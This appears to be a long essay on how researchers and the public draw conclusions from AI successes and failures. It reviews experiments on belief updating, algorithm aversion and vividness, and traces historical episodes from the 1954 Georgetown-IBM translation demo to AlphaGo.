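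*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes a failure that shrank. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could mislead AI systems, but not people, by adding text to the passages in a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary passages and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, so the gap had more than halved, from 42 points to 20.

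Researchers nevertheless kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper that used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", and he found similar statements in other highly cited papers. He also found this delay more generally. In a random sample of ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a successor with nearly the same design got 96%. Readers of the literature on a problem will therefore find successes of the best current systems alongside failures of much older ones.

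No test result could refute some of the claims that Bowman criticises. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition of meaning, but points out that it doesn't imply anything about how well such a system will do on text-only tasks. Other papers cited it as if it did. A sceptic's central claim can thus be as hard to refute as the strong version of scaling.

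Bowman blames much of this underclaiming on researchers' wish to counter hype, but ordinary academic habits would produce a good deal of it anyway. Someone who proposes a new method needs a flaw for it to fix, and so has a reason to describe existing systems at their worst. One paper among Bowman's examples cites Bender and Koller to justify a new training technique, but the technique still uses only text, so their argument applies to it too. Survey writers copy old descriptions without checking them, and careful analysis takes years. Underclaiming is therefore not evidence of a campaign against AI, but outdated reports of failure still mislead readers.

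Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes. He says researchers usually repeat a successful test on the next generation of models but seldom repeat a failed one, so reported failures are more likely to go out of date unnoticed.

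A retest needs fresh examples, as the "strawberry" case showed, and it should also cover neighbouring tasks. The Tower of Hanoi results suggested that models make mistakes often enough to ruin any long sequence of exact steps. If that limit were fixed, it should have stopped agents from finishing ever longer jobs, but METR's time horizons kept growing quickly through 2026. This growth shows that the weakness did not extend to long jobs in general. It doesn't prove that agents could now move the disks without a mistake, because they can check their work as they go.

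The same check works for successes. Another company's system soon produced the unit distance disproof too, and solutions to other problems followed in the summer. By contrast, Weil's claim of ten solved Erdős problems turned out to reflect only a good literature search.

### Changing the standard after a success

Sometimes a person accepts that a system did what it seemed to do, but argues that it was never the right thing to ask for. De Toffoli and Duede make this case about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could pass those ideas on. A proof therefore gives each mathematician a reason to believe the theorem without relying on someone else's word. They hold that a proof should be intelligible to people and shareable between them, and that 17 million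 lines of Lean are neither, so the result is not what mathematicians wanted.

Part of this standard is old, so it is not entirely an ad hoc retreat. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer in 1976, many mathematicians complained that the proof explained nothing. But De Toffoli and Duede also report that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the gold standard, and they suggest that the large number of such proofs from AI may lead the profession to articulate a new ideal. So by their description, part of the standard is still taking shape in response to AI's successes.

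It helps to ask whether people apply the same standard to human work. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof runs to thousands of pages across hundreds of papers and hardly anyone has ever understood all of it. Refusing to count either that proof or the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an achievement would be consistent. Anyone who counts only the older one needs to explain the difference, perhaps by saying that some person understands each part of it.

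It also matters which claim someone is defending with the new standard. De Toffoli and Duede are mainly discussing what mathematics is for, and one can agree with them while concluding that Claude and Alpöge found a correct proof of the most famous open problem in the subject. If a sceptic who said in 2022 that AI would never prove a hard theorem now says that only understanding counts, he has replaced a claim about capability with one about value. He may be right about value, but his earlier prediction was still wrong.

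Marcus's change of target is harder to classify. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. The essay did say that predicting words is not the deep comprehension that "true AI would require", so he did not invent this standard afterwards. It also said that scaling might already be faltering on reasoning, a riskier claim that failed. It is natural for him to emphasise the claim that has not failed, but doing so makes his record look better than it was.

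Enthusiasts move their standards as well. "Scaling" once meant larger models, now also covers longer reasoning, and may come to cover whatever works next. Sceptics benefit from a narrow definition, since if every new technique makes a system no longer "pure" scaling, no later success can count against them. Both sides could prevent this by saying beforehand what would change their minds. De Toffoli and Duede's standard already implies such a test. If somebody turns the Riemann proof into a paper that other mathematicians can follow, as happened with the unit distance disproof, people who object only that nobody understands it should withdraw the objection.

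## How people revise their beliefs after seeing an AI succeed or fail

Researchers have run experiments to measure how people's opinions of an AI system change after they see it get something right or wrong, mostly by asking them to predict how it will do next or to bet money on it. Often a single answer produces no visible change. When people do change their minds, they tend to treat the answer as if a person had given it.

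### Many answers change nothing

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. In each of 30 rounds, a participant saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change after 67% of the 7,200 rounds.

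The researchers compared the ratings with the beta-distribution formula used earlier, treating each person's starting opinion as if it rested on a certain number of past answers. On average, ratings moved about half as far as the formula requires. When only the rounds in which ratings moved are counted, the figure is about 95%. Biswas and colleagues warn that the 95% figure doesn't show that people reason almost perfectly, since it leaves out every round in which someone's rating stayed the same.

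An unchanged rating also does not prove that a participant learned nothing. Suppose she gives the AI an 80% chance of answering correctly and weights that opinion as if it were based on ten past answers. A right answer should raise her estimate to 9/11, or 82%, and a wrong one should lower it to 8/11, or 73%. If she rounds to the nearest five, she will report 80 after the right answer and 75 after the wrong one, so she could learn a little from every success but change her rating only after failures. Ratings moved more often when the result was further from what the person had expected, which fits this account, but the data cannot show whether people who kept the same rating were rounding or ignoring the result.

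### Judging a chatbot like a pupil

Some of an AI's answers change people's beliefs about its ability more than others, partly because of how hard the task looks. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with their ability model, which, like item response theory, gives each person a single level of ability in a subject and each problem a level of difficulty. The model also assumes that a hard problem separates strong pupils from weak ones mainly when someone solves it, and an easy problem mainly when someone fails it.

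Invented numbers show what follows for a teacher who starts with even odds that a pupil is strong:

| What the teacher sees | Chance if the pupil is strong | Chance if the pupil is weak | New belief that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem right | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Easy problem right | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Hard problem wrong | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Easy problem wrong | 2% | 20% | 9% |

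A teacher is right to react strongly when a pupil makes an easy mistake, because pupils learn arithmetic in roughly the same order and strong pupils seldom get the early parts wrong. The version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans, which none of the people they tested did. Suppose a strong chatbot solves 90% of problems and a weak one 70%, however hard people find them. If someone starts out 50% confident that a chatbot is the strong one, any failure should lower that to 25%, and any success should raise it to 56%. Someone who judges the chatbot the way a teacher judges pupils will lower their estimate too much after an easy mistake and raise it too much after a hard success.

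Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and they write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI.

The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who knows exactly how hard each task is for the AI, to 1, for someone who assumes that the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people. The formula comes from modeling a person who takes human difficulty as her best guess and then receives unreliable information about the AI. The less reliable the information, the closer λ should be to 1, so projecting human difficulty onto the AI can be reasonable when information is poor.

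One experiment tested whether people do this by asking 911 participants to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving each of ten problems, with a bonus for accuracy. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, close to its actual 82%. But the estimates fell from about 90% on the problems people found easiest to about 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's actual success rate stayed about the same.

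The estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for people. This seems to be because participants imagined ChatGPT as an excellent student, not because they partly understood that machines are different. Among participants judging people, the most optimistic tenth gave estimates that fell at almost the same rate as those for ChatGPT.

Next, each participant estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, and estimated again. Based on the slopes Dreyfuss and Raux fitted to the answers, a success on a problem that 87% of people miss raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% miss. A failure on an easy problem lowered it only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Impressive successes therefore distorted beliefs more than silly mistakes did. This may be partly because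 participants always had to predict a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem looked more relevant than a failure on an easy one.

### Does practice cure it?

People who use an AI every day see many answers, so Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it succeeded. Half the problems came from the easy set described earlier, on which people did better than the AI, and half from the hard set, on which the AI did better, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

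Someone who believes that a single ability determines performance on all problems will see the AI beat people on hard problems, conclude that it is more able, and give it the easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to do this more often when the AI seemed human. They had one group work with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and seemed to type out its example answers, and another with a nameless "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share choosing the best policy was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

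The two groups had 59 and 58 members, so these percentages amount to 20 people versus nine. In an earlier sample of 309, people also over-used the AI less when it was described as a black box, but they did not choose the best policy more often. Many in that sample had misjudged which problems people found hard, so participants in the later sample were told which problems came from grade school and which from high school. The black-box description also lowered expectations of the AI in general, although the difference in over-use remained after controlling for that.

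Bad luck could explain much of the over-use in either group. If a participant tried the AI on 15 easy problems and a person on the other 15, the AI would look better about 17% of the time, even to somebody with no preconceptions. Giving the AI every problem was also a small mistake, losing on average about one correct answer in 20. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a human-like presentation changes how people learn than that people fail to learn from experience.

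### Mistakes that no person would make

The same reasoning can apply to how odd a mistake looks. Dewey, ParentData's chatbot, matches each parent's question to a library of answers that people have checked. When the match goes wrong, the parent gets a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real conversations in which two parents asked the same thing in different words and got equally useless replies. For example, when two parents asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey told one where in the car to install it and told the other about brands of baby food.

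In one experiment, 905 current or expectant parents saw the chatbot Dewey give three good answers and then two useless ones. Half the parents saw mistakes that a reasonable person might have made, and half saw odder mistakes, like the one about baby food. The drop in belief in Dewey's accuracy was 80% larger after the odder mistakes, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. Of the parents who saw the odder mistakes, 39% asked for a link to Dewey instead of one to a list of articles, compared with 49% of the others. About six parents in the odder-mistakes group used Dewey in the next three weeks, compared with about 15 in the other group, so the evidence on actual use is thin.

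Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the odd mistakes should not have mattered, because Dewey gives whichever answer its software scores highest, and users rate most of its answers as useful. That is true of Dewey, but the parents did not know how it works. Among chatbots in general, one that confuses car seats with baby food may well be worse than one that confuses buying a seat with installing it. The parents' inference was an error only if such chatbots are not worse in general, and the experiment did not measure whether they are.

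In an interview for Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggested that developers could train chatbots to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, instead of just minimising the number of mistakes. Silly failures would then become rarer without the chatbot becoming more reliable elsewhere, so a lack of embarrassing screenshots would be weaker evidence that it was good.

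### From one subject to another

People also have to decide what an AI's answer implies about its ability in other subjects. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make this judgment the human generalization function. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different one, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tests, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles, and the survey did not name any model.

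For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. To collect more informative cases, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and drew most of their 18,972 examples from those pairs. A wrong answer about chemistry was likely to lower people's confidence in the AI on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom did not affect their confidence in its arithmetic. The trained model predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

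People also treated easy and hard questions as the ability model predicts. They seldom expected more of a language model in chemistry after it got a basic question about colour right, but they often expected less after it got the question wrong. Most of these inferences are sensible, because chemistry is related to metabolism in a way that sitcoms mostly aren't to arithmetic. The inferences go wrong when a language model has gaps that a person wouldn't. For example, Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly computed an economic quantity and then failed a simple sum that people who had seen the first answer expected it to get right.

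Vafa and colleagues show with an example that a more capable model can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users notice this and ask it only arithmetic questions. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users reasonably conclude that it can do all three, and if they ask equal numbers of questions about each, a third of its answers will be wrong. The second model is more useful to people who can check its answers but more dangerous for those who can't.

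They then tested eight real models. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4, the largest, matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the worst. For users who demand 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the best. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions the model gets wrong. The gap of 0.013 means people were only one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in those of the top-scoring model. The scores were also calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using predicted rather than actual human beliefs.

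This is weak evidence that larger models mislead people more, but better evidence that they did not mislead people less, since confidence in wrong answers was about 60% for all eight models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and people's expectations have probably changed since.

### An experiment in which easy mistakes hardly mattered

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered a prediction that mistakes on easy tasks would put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, based partly on earlier findings by Dreyfuss and Raux. The 577 American adults in the study saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

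Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool. They would earn 50 cents if they used it and it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, a participant does best by bidding what the chance is worth to her.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen easy failures bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen hard ones bid 25. After statistical adjustment the difference was about one cent, which could easily be due to chance. A difference larger than about four cents is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

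| | School mathematics | Parenting chatbot | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Dreyfuss and Raux | Dreyfuss and Raux | Anthis and colleagues |
| What people saw | One answer | Five conversations, of which two went wrong | Ten attempts, then a summary of the results |
| What they did | Estimated a chance, with a bonus for accuracy | Rated the chatbot and chose a link | Bid their own money to use the tool |
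| Extra effect of mistakes that look worse for a person | About 5 points more lost | 80% more belief lost | About one cent lower bids, not significant |

Participants' bids changed much less than the tool's value did. With a chance to win 50 cents, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents, and one that works half the time is worth 25. Going from one failure in ten to five lowered the value by 20 cents, but it lowered bids by only six, about three-tenths as much. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write a good description, or disliked the risk of losing money. The extra five-point drop after an easy failure in school mathematics would be worth 2.5 cents here. If bids changed at the same rate, they would fall by less than one cent, so by this arithmetic the two experiments hardly disagree.

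The amount of evidence also matters. A participant who has seen one answer has to interpret it using something else, such as how hard the problem looks. After ten attempts and a summary, she can see the tool's failure rate and that it fails on simple diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an AI that doesn't fail like a person as long as they can tell where it fails. In a questionnaire, participants who had seen failures on easy problems lowered their general expectations of AI slightly more than the others did, so people may change their beliefs without changing their bids.

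Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers found this only by searching many subgroups afterwards, though it remained significant after they corrected for that search. People who had already heard that AI fails at odd things may not have been surprised by the easy failures. A direct test of whether the number of failures matters would show some participants one failure and others ten, and ask all of them for both an estimate and a bid.

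### Losing faith in an algorithm

The best-known work on reactions to machine error, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), predates chatbots. It reported five studies, with between 206 and 1,036 participants each, in which people forecast outcomes such as how well business students had done. Participants chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. In one study, they chose between the model and another participant. Before choosing, some had seen the model's past results, some their own, some both and some neither.

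The model was more accurate in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students, and 90–97% more for ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model at work were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even for most of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster, although in one study the difference for that group could have been due to chance. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to bet on that person.

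The paper's title calls this avoidance erroneous, and the choice was a mistake because it cost participants money. The loss of confidence that led to it is easier to defend. In the first study, participants earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of a student's true rank, so the average bonuses show how often forecasts were that close.

| Share of forecasts within five percentiles | Estimate by people who had seen no results | Estimate by people who had seen that forecaster's results | Actual share |
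|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Participants themselves | 37% | 27% | 14% |

Participants had expected far too much of the model, and seeing its mistakes made their expectations more accurate. Many had first trusted it for a bad reason. When that reason disappeared, they did not notice a better one, which was that the model still outperformed them. Participants who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster usually chose the human.

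Some people who avoided the model also had evidence for their choice. In the first study, only 61 of the 90 people who watched both forecasters saw the model do better over 15 forecasts, so nearly a third had reason to trust their own forecasts. In the larger airline study, about 90% of those who watched both saw the model do better, so few had that reason, and avoiding the model was plainly a mistake.

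Later research has found both the same reaction and its opposite. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people again relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. It also reports two possible causes: people expect too much accuracy at the start, and they doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. That doubt was reasonable for a fixed formula but not for chatbots, whose developers release a better model every few months.

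Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were often more willing to follow advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes that work and reports that people may favor or resist algorithms depending on the situation, with experts often more averse than other people. A desire for control also matters. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. These experiments therefore don't show that doubts about AI come from a general human prejudice against machines.

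### Blaming one system for another's failure

People's distrust of an AI system that has made mistakes can extend to other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, on subjects from government benefits to law enforcement, in which people generalised an algorithm's failure more widely than a human official's. For example, if software in one benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, people become more suspicious of software in other offices, while a clerk's mistake does less to make them suspicious of other clerks. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as an outside group whose members are all much alike, and human beings as more varied.

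Whether it is reasonable to generalize from one AI system's failure to another system depends on how alike the two are. Human clerks make largely independent mistakes, but two offices may have bought the same program, and different language models share many of their mistakes. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that two offices use the same software, a proven fault in one office's software should make her at least 50% sure that the other's is faulty too. But it would be wrong to treat the failure of a benefits formula written in 2015 as evidence about a chatbot released in 2026, because the two have little in common beyond being called AI.

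### Does vividness itself persuade?

Vividness seems to make a story easier to remember, but it does not reliably make it more persuasive. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that concrete, emotional information that is easy to picture influences people more than dull, abstract information. *Beyond the obvious*, an article on how people use such information, cites several experiments in favour of this "vividness effect". But *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, a 1982 review by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, found little support for a general effect.

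Later work did not establish that vivid information is reliably more persuasive. In *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984), Kisielius and Sternthal noted that marketers commonly believe it is, but that experiments have found vividness can help persuasion, harm it or make no difference. Their explanation is that vividness makes people recall more of what they already know, and that its effect depends on whether those thoughts are favourable. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they wrote that experiments often find no effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola still had the word "elusive" in its title.

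If Kisielius and Sternthal are right, the strawberry screenshot should make people who remember other chatbot blunders think less of chatbots, but have little effect on people who remember many useful answers. It would therefore widen existing disagreements.

These experiments usually give everyone the same information, in either a vivid or a dull form, and make sure everyone reads it. Outside the laboratory, people share striking cases and skip tables of results. A vivid case can therefore influence opinion a great deal by reaching more people and staying in their memories, even if it is no more convincing than a dull report to someone who reads both. Most of the harm would then come from which cases people see and remember, rather than from vivid cases being more persuasive.

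### Mistakes and reasonable guesses

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to say whether projection is a bias. A typical user knows very little about how an AI works, and her best-tested guide is how a person would do. Without it, she would have to learn about each kind of task separately. If there were 20 kinds of task and she needed five examples of each, she would have to see 100 answers before she could predict much. With the ability model, she can form an opinion from five answers. It will be wrong in places but good enough for some purposes.

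How well human difficulty predicts AI performance also matters. It was useless for predicting ChatGPT's performance on the 414 school problems, but the participants could not have known that from one answer. On other tests it may help a little, as Claude's difficulty ratings did in the work by Shan and colleagues. On those tests, it is reasonable to base an estimate partly, but not entirely, on human difficulty.

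The more information a person has, the stronger the case for calling projection a mistake. Most of the participants who judged ChatGPT in 2023 had never heard of a chatbot that miscounts letters. Someone who knows in December 2026 about both the strawberry screenshot and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has seen directly that different things are hard for machines and for people. She no longer has the excuse of not knowing this if she still concludes from a spelling mistake that a chatbot cannot do mathematics.

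## What earlier waves of AI enthusiasm and doubt got right and wrong

Scientists, journalists and governments have drawn conclusions from striking AI results since the 1950s, and many of those conclusions are now old enough to check. Enthusiasts mostly expected too much too soon. Sceptics were mostly right about the systems that existed at the time, but often wrong about what later systems would do.

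### Sixty Russian sentences

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist in charge, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might be translating in important fields. He also warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

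The 1954 Georgetown-IBM translation program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers picked sentences to fit them. The demonstration proved that a computer could translate those sentences, but it was poor evidence about ordinary Russian, which has tens of thousands of words, many with several meanings. The American government still spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over the following decade.

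Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation at MIT, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was hopeless. He gave the example of a short story in which a boy finds his toy box and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. He was right about existing programs, but today's chatbots translate the sentence correctly, so his failure to imagine such a program was poor evidence that nobody could build one.

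In 1964 the agencies funding the research appointed a committee, known as ALPAC, to review it. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, relied on much broader evidence than anyone had in 1954. In one study, people who read raw machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human ones, and understood 29% less. The committee also found no shortage of human translators. It printed samples of recent machine output and remarked that the 1954 sentences were easier to read. That was because the 1954 sentences had been hand-picked, while the newer samples came from real scientific text, not because the programs had got worse.

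ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and American funding nearly stopped for more than a decade. Its evidence about existing systems was sound, but its forecast was too strong. In 1970 the US Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian, and from 1977 another program translated Canada's weather bulletins. Systran was useful because its readers would accept rough text, and the weather program was useful because it had to handle only a narrow kind of sentence. ALPAC had mainly asked whether machines could replace human translators, who were skilled and inexpensive.

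### A philosopher loses at chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found that in translation, game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition, quick success on simple tasks had led researchers to expect more of the same, and then progress had slowed. He pointed out that Newell and Simon's own chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

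That description went out of date within two years. Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, wrote a much better program called Mac Hack, which in 1967 became the first to win a tournament game against a person. The same year Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician and one of Dreyfus's fiercest critics, arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers joked that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had only described the programs of 1965.

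Dreyfus's loss to the chess program Mac Hack was a poor test of his larger claim. He thought that strong players sense which part of the board matters before they calculate any moves, that computers can only calculate, and that calculation would not be enough for difficult tasks. A program that beats a casual player could still get stuck far below master level, so Mac Hack's win was nearly as likely if Dreyfus was right as if he was wrong. Thirty years later a computer beat the world champion largely by calculating moves, which refuted his view about chess. Simon and Newell had predicted that this would happen within ten years, but it took forty.

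### What a perceptron cannot compute

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After fifty trials, it had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

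Marvin Minsky and Papert replied with mathematics in *Perceptrons* (1969). A simple perceptron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and answers yes if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ,

where θ is a threshold. Suppose we want it to say yes when exactly one input is 1. With both inputs at 0 it must say no, so θ is at least 0. With only the first input at 1 it must say yes, so w₁ > θ, and similarly w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, which is at least θ, so it will also say yes when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights can avoid this. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results about pictures. For example, if a perceptron is to tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, at least one of its units has to look at every dot.

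An extra layer solves the two-input problem. One unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and another outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5; each outputs 0 otherwise. A third unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Researchers in 1969 knew that layered networks could solve such problems, but had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension [to several layers] is sterile", and called it an important problem to confirm or reject that judgment.

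Interest in neural networks was already fading when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, so the book deserves only part of the blame for the lean years that followed. Its theorems about single-layer perceptrons are still true, but its suggestion that adding layers would not help much was an unproven intuition. Readers who took the theorems to show that neural networks had no future were relying on that intuition. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train layered networks to find useful intermediate features, and networks with many layers now run every leading chatbot.

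### The Lighthill report and a late defence

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluids, for an outside opinion of AI. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised. He most respected the work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, and least respected the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. His main technical argument was the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies with every step it looks ahead. A program that did well in a toy world of a few blocks would therefore have too many possibilities to consider in the real world.

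The council cut its support, and for the rest of the decade serious AI research in Britain survived at only a few universities. The government started spending heavily again in 1983, partly in response to a large Japanese programme.

Chess shows that the combinatorial explosion is real but was a weaker argument than it seemed. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ten moves ahead (five for each side) means considering 35¹⁰ positions, or nearly 3 × 10¹⁵. At 200 million positions a second, that would take 160 days. But a program need not examine further replies to a move it already knows to be bad. With the best possible ordering of moves, this leaves about 2 × 35⁵ positions, or 105 million, which would take half a second. The number still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, but the exponent grows only half as fast.

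*A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (Meyer, 2018) is the most thorough modern defence of Lighthill. Meyer argues that AI is ordinary programming described in terms of human intelligence, and that faster computers and "deep learning" changed nothing essential. He points to grandmasters who had found strong opening moves that computers missed, and to world champion Magnus Carlsen's use of offbeat openings to avoid lines that programs had analysed deeply. From these cases he predicted that more and more top players would be able to beat computers.

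Meyer was right that players had learned to use chess programs as tools, but his forecast was already failing when he made it. Leading programs had been beating the strongest grandmasters for more than a decade. Four months before his paper, DeepMind had announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and did not lose any of 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. It had learned which moves were worth considering, roughly the skill Dreyfus thought computers would lack. Meyer relied on a handful of brilliant openings picked from thousands of games, but the results of matches between people and programs were a much better guide.

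### Experts, champions and narrow skill

The next wave of enthusiasm rested on real successes with *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend drugs for serious infections. In a 1979 study, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had recommended them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. MYCIN's lead over the best of the five was small enough to be luck, but it clearly performed at about the doctors' level on those ten cases.

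Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, but a commercial system called XCON did better. The Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check that computer orders included the right parts, and credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. By the mid-1980s companies were spending around a billion dollars a year on expert systems. But XCON's success depended on constant repairs. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and its engineers changed roughly half of them every year. Firms that bought expert systems after hearing about XCON often lacked both a task that suited rules and the staff to maintain them. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that many of these systems ran on collapsed, and much of the industry followed.

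Before the AI boom of the 1980s collapsed, a 1984 panel at the main American AI conference, called *The Dark Ages of AI*, warned that expectations had grown beyond what anyone could deliver. Its members had already seen the promises of the 1950s and 1960s end in disappointment.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Newsweek had put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". The result was conclusive evidence about computer chess but almost none about intelligence in general. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, using special chips and chess knowledge its makers had supplied, but it could only play chess and could not learn draughts. A person who plays chess at that level certainly has a good memory and great powers of concentration, and could learn draughts in an afternoon.

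In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at go. The game has about 250 legal moves per turn, and programs still lost to ordinary amateurs. In March 2016, 19 years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. The programs' failure in 1997 was evidence about Deep Blue's method, which does not work well in go because it is hard to tell by a simple count who is ahead. Hut's prediction assumed that nobody would find another method. AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned to judge positions from millions of human moves and then from playing against themselves.

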